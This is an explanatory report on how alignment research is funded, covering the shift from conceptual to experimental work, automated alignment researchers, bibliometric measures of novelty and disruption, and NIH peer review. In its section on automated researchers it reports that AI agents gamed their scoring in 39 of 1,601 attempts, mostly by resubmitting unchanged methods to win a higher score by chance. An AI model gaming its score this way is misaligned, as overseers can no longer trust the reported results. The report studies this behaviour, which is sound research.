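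RLHF offered researchers both a score and a better product, so this history can't show which of the two drew them in. If it was the score, a philanthropic funder could help by asking for fewer measurable results. But that would change very little if researchers were drawn by the product and the salaries and prestige that came with it.

According to a commenter on Ngo's post, researchers at ACS, a small alignment group, discussed several ways of getting more out of language models in early 2023. They published none of them and worked instead on a theory of agents made up of other agents. The commenter says that ACS then had trouble keeping people and getting funding, and that a group gets almost no credit for steps it chooses not to take. This account fits Wentworth's selection model, though funders may have had other reasons for holding back.

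### What the counts can show

Better data would help settle how far the field has moved. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) takes the projects and mentor streams advertised by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and sorts them by research theme. Garg treats each project as a bet on where the next researchers should go. These four fellowships offer newcomers short periods of supervised research, and are among the places where Alice and Bob start in Wentworth's story, so their lists are a reasonable guide to what the field offers new entrants.

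A count like this covers only one point in time, so finding a trend would require applying the same labels to the lists from earlier years. A project's theme also doesn't determine its method, since a project on deception could be an experiment or an argument about what deception is. Because fellowships are short, mentors have good reason to offer work that a beginner can finish quickly. They could therefore advertise mostly experiments even if half the field's senior researchers did conceptual work.

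The share of alignment research that is experimental has plausibly grown, and Ngo's history supports this, but the size of the increase is unknown. Grant databases are too incomplete to measure it, and there seems to be no survey that classifies alignment papers by method consistently over several years.

Even a reliably measured fall in the share of conceptual work might not mean that less of it is being done. Suppose companies employ 100 alignment researchers, all of them experimenters, and another 100 people work elsewhere, half of them on conceptual questions, so that conceptual researchers make up 25% of the field. If the companies grow to 500 and the rest of the field to 200, with the same mix in each, the conceptual share falls to 14% while the number of conceptual researchers doubles from 50 to 100. The field was small enough for hiring to have this effect. *Nobody's on the ball on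 AGI alignment*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted an estimate of 300 full-time technical researchers as plausible.

The counts are even weaker evidence about causes. Selection, flinching from hard problems, company hiring, funders' preferences and an honest change of mind would all produce long lists of experimental projects. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job after concluding that current strategies would be enough and that there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Someone who leaves for that reason isn't avoiding a hard problem, even if, as the article maintains, some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

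A funder could use its own records to separate these causes. It could take applicants whom reviewers initially rated equally and check whether those working on problems with quick results were more likely to still have funding three years later. A large gap would support the selection model, especially if those who lost funding had wanted to continue.

### The case for working on real models

The growth of experimental work may be a sensible response to how AI has developed. Ngo, who now favours the mathematical study of agents, accepts that Christiano was right to expect very capable AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Developers have come much closer to such AI mainly by training larger networks and seeing what worked. Confident theorists sometimes hindered this progress. Senior scientists at DeepMind had strong views about which insights AI needed, and Ngo thinks this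 is why the company paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalled expecting DeepMind's own early chatbot to fail because reinforcement learning alone "seemed too easy", yet it worked when his colleagues tried it.

Older theoretical programmes in alignment have also delivered less than their supporters hoped. MIRI, which did more than any other organization to start them, turned to policy and public communication in 2024 because it no longer expected its technical research to succeed in time. Only a handful of people ever worked on MIRI's questions, so the lack of success doesn't prove that the questions were wrong. But a funder considering a similar programme should want a reason to expect better results.

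The strongest argument for experiments is that they expose mistakes early. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has reorganized its work around this idea. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks problems that are on the critical path to advanced AI going well and where it has a comparative advantage, and it measures its progress by empirical feedback.

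Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize the ILIAD conference that Wentworth praises, replied to Wentworth that blanket dismissals of mainstream research were silly. One of his examples of exciting work was the sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a network's activity into parts that people can interpret. In 2025 Nanda's team published negative results for these tools on practical tasks. The tools worked less well than Gietelink Oldenziel had hoped, but experimenters learned this within months, and purely conceptual research rarely gets such clear feedback.

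Gietelink Oldenziel's reply is more persuasive because he wants more theory himself. He considers it neglected and possibly crucial, but thinks it could easily arrive too late or fail while more practical methods succeed. He also expects any successful theory to draw on ordinary experiments with deep learning. If so, experimental work competes with theorists for money but also produces much of what they need to explain.

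A later reviewer of Wentworth's post argues more bluntly that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritization of tractable problems. The reviewer adds, citing the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth is right, though, that tractability alone can't determine which problems to work on. If researchers can make twice as much progress on one problem as on another, but solving it matters a tenth as much, it is still the worse choice.

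Experiments also can't catch every mistake early, because researchers can test a safety method only on today's models, and the worst errors may not appear until models are much more powerful.

### How companies choose their projects

Companies have further reasons to prefer experiments. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) explains that companies like OpenAI are well placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI puts much of its internal effort into methods that can keep pace as models become more capable, and it wants safety work closely tied to building and releasing models. It releases more capable models gradually, partly to collect evidence about which safeguards work.

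This is the same argument from comparative advantage that Nanda's team uses, and it is reasonable for each company on its own. A company with an unreleased model can run experiments that hardly anyone else can, but its computers do little to help someone define an agent. In an early paper that Ngo quotes, Anthropic defended direct work more generally, arguing that anyone who can address a problem directly needs a good excuse not to, and that capable language models had removed the old excuse. Ngo objects that Anthropic was building those models itself, partly to have something to align.

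Wentworth suspects that companies also choose the theories that suit them. In the post's hypothetical example, a chief executive hears from two safety thinkers, one whose views rule out racing to build advanced AI and one whose views might just permit it, and adopts the second thinker's views. This is speculation about motives, but something similar can happen without bad motives. People who think a company's whole approach is mistaken are less likely to join or stay, and nobody inside the firm has an obvious reason to sponsor research that might show the next model should not exist.

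OpenAI accepts that its own priorities leave gaps. When it announced a $7.5 million grant to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, it wrote that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". It wants independent teams to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one company's plans. Its main reason is that today's dominant methods may fail to scale. Research that depends on them would then lose much of its value at once, while work built on different assumptions might still be useful.

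The insurance argument holds even for someone who thinks the dominant methods will probably succeed. Suppose they have an 80% chance of success. A conceptual project worth 10 if they fail and nothing if they succeed has an expected value of 2. An experimental project worth 2 if they succeed and nothing if they fail has a lower expected value, 1.6. The conclusion depends on the conceptual project having a real chance of producing something useful if the dominant methods fail, and OpenAI gives no estimate of that chance.

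OpenAI's grant of about £5.6 million is roughly a fifth of a fund that exceeds £27 million, and OpenAI has no influence over which projects receive the money. The fund's topics include computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. Reviewers can check proofs in several of these fields, so funding for outside theoretical research doesn't always go to the questions that are hardest to evaluate.

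### Automated researchers and the problems with scores

AI systems have recently become good at part of this work, which affects what human researchers should do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small open models. All ten already had public benchmarks, and they included deception, hallucination and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

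For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on a single GPU, and receive a score. The score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed. A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero, however well it did on the others. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following were disqualified.

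The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

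For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost about $128 over that time at the quoted rate of $4 an hour each, not counting the GPUs. A human idea could cost up to $1,200 at the researchers' rate of $150 an hour.

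Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150, so its score is partly luck. In a further test, 30 new runs that started from human ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This is better evidence that the agents didn't need a researcher to choose their direction, although all the runs drew on literature written by people.

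The agents' methods varied little. On sycophancy, 98% took the same basic approach, from the dominant literature. Runs that explored more broadly didn't score better, though. When a problem has a fast and fairly reliable score, refining a known approach can apparently work well. The case for paying people to explore is therefore weaker on such problems than on those where the known approaches may all be wrong.

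### Where people are still needed

If agents can do this work for a few dollars an hour, a funder might conclude that people should move to problems without metrics. Chen and colleagues propose keeping people involved in the measurable work, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining those methods. They chose to work on measurable faults partly because automating that work is safer than automating hard-to-supervise tasks, where Bowkis and colleagues fear that errors will go undetected.

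Automation lowers the value of human work on benchmarked problems, so people should stop doing what agents do more cheaply. But it doesn't make conceptual work more productive. Suppose a year of a person's time was worth 3 on benchmarked faults, 2 on developing tests for new faults and 1 on conceptual questions, and automation cuts the first figure to 0.5. The person should then move to developing tests. A funder needs a separate reason to think that conceptual work is worth more than developing tests.

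Plenty of work between the two requires people. Some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so nobody can try hundreds of fixes in a weekend. Part of this work is conceptual, since a benchmark for "concealing uncertainty" requires somebody to decide which uncertainties a model should have disclosed. But much of it is experimental and needs computing power as well as people.

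If Wentworth is even partly right that few researchers can start making progress on the hardest problems, a funder can't turn a good experimenter into a good theorist by changing the terms of a grant. Automation should therefore influence whom a funder recruits next more than what it asks of its current grantees.

Ngo would object to paying for the automation. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, an earlier post by Ngo in the same series, lists building automated alignment researchers among the strategies likely to repeat past mistakes, because such work closely resembles making AI more capable. However, this objection is to developing the agents, which companies will probably keep doing whatever philanthropists do.

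The result is most useful to funders when they assess individual proposals. If a benchmark could score the proposed work within about an hour, the applicant should explain what a person would add. The applicant may have a good answer, such as that the benchmark doesn't measure what people think it does.

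## How studies measure novelty and breakthroughs

Manso's model predicts that researchers will explore more if their funder tolerates early failure and rewards later success. Testing this on working scientists requires deciding which of them explored and which found something important. No expert has time to read all the papers, so economists and sociologists of science rely mainly on bibliographic records. Most of the evidence on funding schemes depends on a few measures computed from these records, and some are much more trustworthy than others.

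### Highly cited papers

The simplest measure is how many of a scientist's papers are among the most cited. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so researchers compare each paper only with others from the same year. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) used this method to compare Howard Hughes investigators with other prominent biologists. They excluded review articles, which attract more citations than their originality warrants. A life-science paper from 1980 needed at least 98 citations to enter the top 5% for its year, while one from 2000 needed only 57.

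People who take more risks should also fail more often, so Azoulay and colleagues also counted two kinds of failure. The first was papers in the bottom quarter for their year, which had about three citations or fewer. The second was papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had published before the award. If a scheme produces more papers at both extremes, its scientists are probably taking risks. If it produces more only at the top, the funder may just have picked people who were already improving.

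The number of top papers can rise while their share falls. Suppose a scientist publishes 20 papers, two of them in the top 5%. After getting a larger grant, the scientist publishes 60, with four in the top 5%. The number has doubled, but the share has fallen from 10% to under 7%. A funder comparing two schemes therefore needs to know which figure a study reports and how much each scheme spent.

### Unusual combinations and new topics

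Citations measure how much attention a paper received, not how new it was. Researchers have based several measures of novelty on what a paper draws on, assuming that new ideas usually combine old ones.

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, applied this idea to 17.9 million papers. They counted how often each pair of journals in a paper's reference list appeared together across all papers published that year. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number to and from each paper the same, to see how often the pair would appear by chance. In 1980, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* with *Experientia* far more often than chance would predict, and with *Life Sciences* far less often.

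Each paper got two scores, one for its typical pair of cited journals and one for its more unusual pairs. Papers whose typical pairs were very conventional, but which also included some unusual ones, reached the top 5% by citations 9.1% of the time. Papers with unusual pairs but less conventional typical pairs did so 5.3% of the time, barely above average. The rate was 2.1% for papers with neither feature. The papers most likely to be highly cited mostly relied on familiar material, and a funder who looked only for the strangest reference lists would miss many of them.

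Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, measured a paper's novelty by looking in its references for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Pairs with less in common added more to the paper's score. Only 11% of the roughly one million papers they studied cited such a pair. They called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

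Both methods use the journals a paper cites as a proxy for its ideas. A philosophy paper that makes a new argument but cites only the usual philosophy journals gets no credit for novelty, though adding a stray reference to a soil chemistry journal may give it some.

Keywords come closer to measuring exploration by a particular person. The US National Library of Medicine assigns standard keywords to biomedical papers, and Azoulay and colleagues dated each keyword from its first appearance in the library's database. If a 1996 paper has keywords that first appeared in 1966, 1986 and 1994, their average age is 14 years. A lower average suggests newer topics. The researchers also checked how much a scientist's keywords overlapped before and after an award, which shows whether the scientist changed direction. But changing direction isn't an achievement in itself, and the scientist may have been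 following a fashion.

### Late recognition

Novel papers are riskier than ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues followed papers published in 2001 for 14 years and compared highly novel papers with similar papers that had no new combinations. The citation counts of the highly novel papers were 15% more dispersed, and their odds of being among the top 1% most cited were 40% higher. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of being in that group, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance. A funder would need several thousand such papers to detect the difference reliably, so it can't reasonably judge one researcher by whether they produced a top-cited paper.

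In the first three years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, and they became more likely to be only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. Novel papers also appeared in less prominent journals, and their citation advantage came more from other fields than from their own.

Suppose a researcher on a three-year grant publishes a highly novel paper at the end of the second year. When the funder decides on renewal a year later, the paper will probably look worse by citations than a conventional paper of the same age. A funder who relies on citations will therefore tend to drop the people whose work would have done best later. This consistent bias against novel work is a stronger reason for caution than the usual complaint that early citations are noisy.

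The study doesn't show that encouraging researchers to do more novel work would produce more hits. Scientists who attempt unusual combinations may also be more able or better connected, and Wang and colleagues could adjust only for things like field and number of authors.

### The disruption index

Some discoveries replace earlier work, while others build on it. The disruption index tries to tell them apart by looking at what later authors cite. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *c* the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Then

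D = (a − b)/(a + b + c).

If *a*, *b* and *c* are 60, 20 and 20, D is 40/100, or 0.4. D ranges from −1 to 1, and a paper scores 1 only if later authors cite it and none of them cites any of its references.

The score depends heavily on the reference list, even when the discovery is the same. Suppose the author had also cited a popular textbook that appears in 900 other papers. Then *c* rises to 920 and D falls from 0.4 to 0.04. If 20 of the 60 papers in *a* also cite the textbook, they move to *b*, and D falls to zero. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found that across 47 million papers the average score fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 items, then stayed near zero.

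Missing data cause an even larger error. If a database records no references for a paper, *b* and *c* are zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argued that such papers explained a 2023 finding by Park, Leahey and Funk that science had become less disruptive since the 1950s. A fault in plotting software had left 972,161 papers with perfect scores out of the published charts, though the calculations included them. Without these papers, the decline almost vanished. Holst and colleagues also checked a random sample of papers with no recorded references and found that 93% did have references.

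Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that their critics' data contained three times as many papers with no recorded references as their own, and that the decline still appeared in the critics' statistical model. *Nature* published the critique in August 2026 under a more modest title, which Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026) gives as "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". Whoever is right about the trend, anyone comparing funding schemes should leave out papers with no recorded references, because including them may make the scheme with worse records appear to support more disruptive science.

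A similar dispute affects the common advice to fund small groups. Wu, Wang and Evans reported in 2019 that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. Huang and Xie object that large teams cite more references, which lowers their disruption scores. When they deleted references at random until teams of every size had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) defends the original finding by comparing papers with equally long reference lists. Papers by several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be in the bottom 5% for disruption. But this doesn't show that small teams produce more of the highly disruptive papers, so a funder shouldn't put much weight on the small-team finding for now.

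### Which measures pick out prizewinning work

Researchers can check a measure by seeing whether it gives high scores to work that experts already consider important. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested eight disruption indices and plain citation counts on 10.7 million papers from 1990 to 2020. Each figure below is the probability that a random honoured paper scores higher than a random paper from the whole set, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The one-reference index is Huang and Xie's alternative, which calculates disruption against each reference separately and averages the results.

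| Honoured papers | Number | Disruption index | One-reference index | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computing) | 35 | 0.632 | 0.725 | 0.825 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 196 | 0.305 | 0.900 | 0.969 |
| Nobel Prize | 63 | 0.532 | 0.977 | 0.999 |
| Physical Review Milestones | 51 | 0.621 | 0.876 | 0.985 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 247 | 0.248 | 0.911 | 0.987 |

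Citations did best in every row. The original disruption index barely beat chance for Nobel papers and did much worse than chance for Lasker papers. Adding it to citations did not improve results for Nobel papers and improved them only slightly for the 35 Turing papers. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), which used 302 Nobel papers, similarly found that, after allowing for citations, a higher disruption score did not significantly raise the odds that a paper had won.

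Lin and colleagues reply that the index was never meant to find important papers in general. In 1995, for example, one team produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, in rubidium, and another soon made a much larger one in sodium. The sodium paper contributed to a Nobel Prize, but it extended the rubidium work and has a disruption score of −0.55. Lin and colleagues found that Nobel papers were unusually common at both ends of the scale, and that 21% had negative scores. Ignoring the sign raised the index's success at identifying Nobel papers from 0.78 to 0.89.

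The one-reference index gives the sodium paper a score of +0.61. Lin and colleagues attribute this to references with few citations. If 100 papers cite a discovery and only 40 cite one of its references, at most 40 can cite both, so the score against that reference can't fall below 0.2. A long list of rarely cited references therefore raises the average. Zhou and colleagues also found that this index rated review articles as more disruptive, on average, than original research, which is hard to reconcile with its purpose.

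Lin and colleagues' defence is fair, but it means a funder can't treat a high disruption score as a sign of success. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) adds that many breakthroughs answer questions their field was already asking, so they need not displace earlier work. The index's test results also vary between datasets. For Nobel papers, the original index scored 0.53 in Zhou and colleagues' test and 0.78 in Lin and colleagues', which used a different database and papers spanning more than a century.

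Citation counts are much better at confirming a paper's reputation than at finding the next breakthrough. The unrounded score for Nobel papers is 0.9986, so about 15,000 of the 10.7 million papers still outranked the average Nobel paper. The counts can also include citations made after the prize, when the paper was already famous.

Useful tools can also look disruptive. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, found that in 74% of citations that count as disruptive, the later author also ignored everything built on the cited paper. They interpret this as a sign that the later author used the paper as a ready-made part. For example, the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cites the layer normalization technique this way. An alignment benchmark or software package would probably collect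 many such citations, while a paper arguing that the benchmark measures the wrong thing might collect few.

### Applying the measures to conceptual alignment research

Biomedicine has journals, standard keywords and huge numbers of papers, so a funder can still use these measures to learn something about how funding schemes worked there. Using them to assess conceptual alignment researchers would be much harder to defend.

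Many of these researchers publish on forums, as Wentworth and adamShimi did, and the usual databases don't count forum posts as papers. In *The geography of novel and atypical research*, Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) repeated Uzzi and colleagues' method on 56 million journal articles and had to ignore the 10% of references that went to other documents, such as books and conference papers. A conceptual alignment paper could easily lose most of its references this way. Adding forum posts to the database might make the measurements worse. Their authors usually cite by linking from the text, so a careless import would record no references and give each post the maximum disruption score on its first citation.

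The field is also too small for percentiles to be very informative. Suppose it produces 200 conceptual papers a year, with two in the top 1%. A funder supports ten people who publish 150 papers between them over five years. If their work is exactly average, the funder should expect 1.5 papers in the top 1%, but there is nearly a one-in-five chance of three or more. The group would look at least twice as good as average through luck alone. Comparing the papers with all of machine learning would give larger numbers, but would mostly measure how popular the topic was.

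Late recognition is a particular problem in such a young field. The 14-year window that Wang and colleagues used would end in 2033 for Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper on learned goals, and in 2035 for the report on eliciting latent knowledge. Many alignment funders expect the decisive years for AI to come before then.

Citations within a small community also reflect few independent judgements. If most newcomers learn the field from the same reading list, the work on that list will be cited whether or not it is right. In the earlier example of Wentworth's selection effect, only three people were still working on hard problems after three years. A very good paper on one of those problems might have only three natural readers, while a mediocre paper on an easier problem might have 26.

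Conceptual work may lose citations by succeeding. Suppose a researcher shows convincingly that a popular safety method cannot scale, and the people working on it move to something else. They save years of effort, but they stop writing the papers that would have cited the argument.

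## Project grants chosen by peer review

Most public research money goes out as project grants, which funders usually award to the proposals that reviewers score highest. The US government invested more than $95 billion in science in 2021. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) reports that agencies allocated the vast majority of it through some form of peer review. The best evidence on how unusual ideas fare in peer review comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US agency and the world's largest funder of life sciences research.

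### From call to renewal

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, sent the NIH an application with three projects. Azoulay and colleagues report that the reviewers liked two of them. The third was an attempt at gene targeting, which means changing one chosen gene in a living mammalian cell. Capecchi had noticed that these cells can swap matching stretches of DNA, and he wanted to use this to replace a gene with an altered copy. The reviewers thought the new DNA had very little chance of finding its match. Capecchi recalls in *Gene Targeting* that they concluded the experiments were "not worthy of pursuit".

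An idea like this can drop out at several points, including before anybody applies, because reviewers want reasons to think a project will work. In an experiment with mock reviews, *Peer review* (2022) found that a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did. Preliminary data can make a project look less risky, but a researcher with a new idea may need a grant to collect them. Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, proposed a trial in which the NIH would tell a random group of grantees to leave preliminary data out of their renewal applications, to see whether they then chose bolder work. Conceptual researchers have the advantage that they can write a ten-page argument without a laboratory, but it may just give sceptical reviewers more to disagree about instead of showing them that something worked, as early data can.

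An application must next score well with an NIH panel of about 20 members, two to five of whom read it closely. These readers score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor) on significance, innovation, approach, investigator and environment, and also give it an overall score. After a discussion, every member of the panel gives an overall score. The NIH averages these and funds applications from best score to worst until the money runs out, departing from that order about 5% of the time. In 2015 it funded only 16% of new applications for its standard grant, the R01, so an applicant generally needs good scores from nearly every member.

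Suppose ten reviewers score two proposals on a scale where 1 is the best score. All ten give the safe proposal a 3, while five give the unusual one a 1 and five give it a 6. The safe proposal wins with an average of 3 against 3.5, even though half the panel thought the unusual one was exceptional.

Funded researchers are then expected to do the work they were funded for, but Capecchi spent most of his NIH grant on the project the NIH had rejected, not the two it had liked. "It was a big gamble," he wrote, in an account quoted by the Good Science Project, a group that campaigns for changes in research funding. Without strong results in four years, his NIH funding would have ended. By 1984 he was confident that gene targeting worked in cultured cells, and he applied again. The new critique began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for the method.

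The reviewers were right that success was unlikely in any one cell. Capecchi's team found that new DNA landed in the right place about once for every 1,000 times it landed somewhere random. But the reviewers were wrong to think this made the experiments pointless, because Capecchi had designed them to detect very rare events. His success is also only one case, and people rarely collect stories about researchers who diverted a grant into a long shot and got nothing.

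Loose supervision saved Capecchi's project, because the NIH let him spend money on it that had been granted for other work. He also had a result that convinced the people who had doubted him. But a theorist who diverted a grant into redefining agency would have an argument to show after four years, and the reviewers might be as sceptical as before.

### The penalty for risk at renewal

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) tests whether the NIH was less likely to renew grants that had funded riskier research. It covers 103,164 cycles of R01 funding between 1980 and 2015, where a cycle is the period between one competition and the next. The NIH renewed 45% of them. The study measures risk in four ways, using the papers that acknowledged each grant, and compares the riskiest tenth of cycles with the safest tenth after adjusting for factors such as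 the investigator's age and record, the institution and the reviewing panel.

| Measure of risk | What counts as risky | Lower renewal rate, in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap in citations between the grant's best and worst papers | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Disruption | A high disruption score for the grant's most disruptive paper | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | Pairs of keywords the investigator had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 | 15.2% |
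| Standing out | Pairs of keywords found in no comparable NIH grant that year | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Disruption has the largest penalty but is the least trustworthy measure, because the score depends heavily on a paper's reference list. On the measure of extreme outcomes, a grant with one very poor paper counts as risky even if its best paper was ordinary, so part of that penalty may be for weak work. The penalties remained after adjustment for the number of papers and the standing of the journals, though some shrank.

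A further problem is that investigators who pivot to another subject may not want to renew the old grant, and the public data don't show who applied. Azoulay and Greenblatt think most investigators applied, because the NIH renewed 35.9% of the cycles in their sample that came up in 2015, close to the 34.5% success rate for renewal applications that year. They also found a similar penalty when the investigator had proposed the change of direction in the original application, so a panel's initial approval of a risk seems to give little protection at renewal.

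Grants for novel research, meaning those whose papers used keyword pairs that had entered the biomedical literature in the past three years, were more likely to be renewed. The increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. Panels apparently like new topics, as long as the researcher stays close enough to the field and to earlier work.

A penalty for risk could be reasonable, since researchers may be too optimistic about their own risky projects. Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think this one is too large. First, on most measures the penalty was larger for new investigators and novel research, where panels know least about a project's value and have most to learn by letting it continue, though some of these estimates are imprecise. Second, among the grants the NIH renewed, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often, which suggests that risky projects had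 to meet a higher standard. This evidence is weaker for two reasons. The pattern reversed for extreme outcomes after adjustment for the grant's earlier productivity. And if the value of risky projects varies more, those that meet a given standard will tend to be better on average even when the standard is the same for all projects.

The size of the penalty probably differs in alignment, where few funders have panels of 20 or decades of renewals. But the pivoting result should worry anyone who funds conceptual work. A researcher may spend a year on a question, conclude that it was badly posed, and move to a better one. This counts as a risky pivot under the keyword measure, although it may be the grant's most useful result.

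### Reviewers' own judgement

In a 2016 experiment at a medical school, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 research proposals among 142 expert evaluators. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own area of expertise. The experiment came closer than administrative records can to showing how a proposal's novelty and a reviewer's knowledge of its subject affect the reviewer's judgment.

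The result from Boudreau and colleagues is compatible with novelty being rewarded at renewal, because they studied proposals for new projects. An investigator who applies for renewal has already had years to make a new idea work, as Capecchi had by 1984.

Specialists' tendency to give lower scores to proposals close to their own work is awkward for a small field. They may see flaws that outsiders miss, in which case their low scores are useful, or they may be defending their own approach. In conceptual alignment research, the people who understand a proposal best have often spent years on a rival theory. A funder who replaces them with outsiders gets higher scores from people who may not follow the argument.

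Carson and colleagues asked how scientists would use the scores if they chose which projects to fund. They recruited 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants. In each of four rounds, participants ranked four real but anonymous projects for funding, each with a set of invented reviewer scores. If scientists agreed with the NIH's rule, they would look only at the average score.

The average score mattered most. Raising it by one standard deviation increased a project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points. But scientists also preferred projects on which the reviewers disagreed, and a similar rise in the variance of the scores added 1.8 percentage points. On the nine-point scale, they would accept an average 0.1 points worse for each extra unit of variance. In the earlier example, the unusual proposal's scores have a variance of 6.25, which is worth about 0.6 points. It trailed by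 half a point, so by this rule it would win.

Participants cared more about disagreement when a project was closer to their own research, so experts may score proposals in their own area harshly but be more willing to back them when they can see that others love them. In a separate experiment with 250 scientists, those who had to cut a project tended to drop one that had divided the reviewers, so a tight budget probably makes panels more cautious.

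Applying the more expert participants' preferences to scores from this and earlier studies changed about 10% of funding decisions when money was tight, and applying the whole sample's preferences changed about 5%. The effect is modest, and the participants' choices were hypothetical. Carson and colleagues also had no data on how controversial projects turned out, so their results show what scientists want from a funding rule but not whether that rule would produce better science.

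### How well scores predict results

A funder might tolerate these biases if panels were good at identifying the projects that will succeed. Li and Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), the largest study to find that they are, covered more than 130,000 R01 grants. Among funded grants, those scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers, after adjusting for the applicant's record and other characteristics. Panels therefore seem to learn something from a proposal that they could not learn from a CV.

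Lauer and colleagues (2015) reached a less favorable conclusion from 6,873 grants in heart research. Better scores were associated with more highly cited papers, but the scores barely distinguished successful grants from unsuccessful ones. A randomly chosen successful grant had a 52% chance of having a better score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one (an area under the curve of 0.52), compared with 50% for a coin toss. Better-scored grants also got larger budgets, and scores did not predict highly cited papers per dollar.

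The two findings are compatible. If scores follow a bell curve, an area of 0.52 means that successful grants scored only about 0.07 standard deviations better on average. That small advantage adds up over tens of thousands of grants, but the scores are very little help in choosing between two good proposals.

Both studies covered only funded grants, so they understate how well scores predict results across all applicants. Suppose scores and later results have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications, and the funder pays for the top-scoring 16%. The funded applications have similar scores, so the correlation among them falls to about 0.25. A panel could be good at rejecting hopeless proposals and still appear to predict results poorly in this data.

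Other distortions are harder to predict. An official who funds a low-scoring application out of order probably sees some merit that the score didn't reflect, so these grants may do unusually well and make the scores look less predictive. Larger budgets for high scorers have the opposite effect. Nobody knows what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

Scores can also depend on who happens to be on the panel. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) took the scores for 2,705 proposals to Australia's main medical research funder and simulated different panels by resampling the members' marks. Of the proposals that had won funding, 41% won with every simulated panel and 59% lost with at least one. The 59% includes proposals that nearly always won as well as those that won half the time. This variation is one reason why some funders now use lotteries for borderline cases.

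The results on prediction are least useful for conceptual work. They measure success mainly by citations, which conventional papers receive sooner, so a panel could predict citations well by avoiding the proposals that a funder of conceptual research wants.

### The Alignment Project

The largest recent test of project grants in alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. Its initial £15 million was a lot for the field, since Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

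UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so fewer than 8% succeeded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

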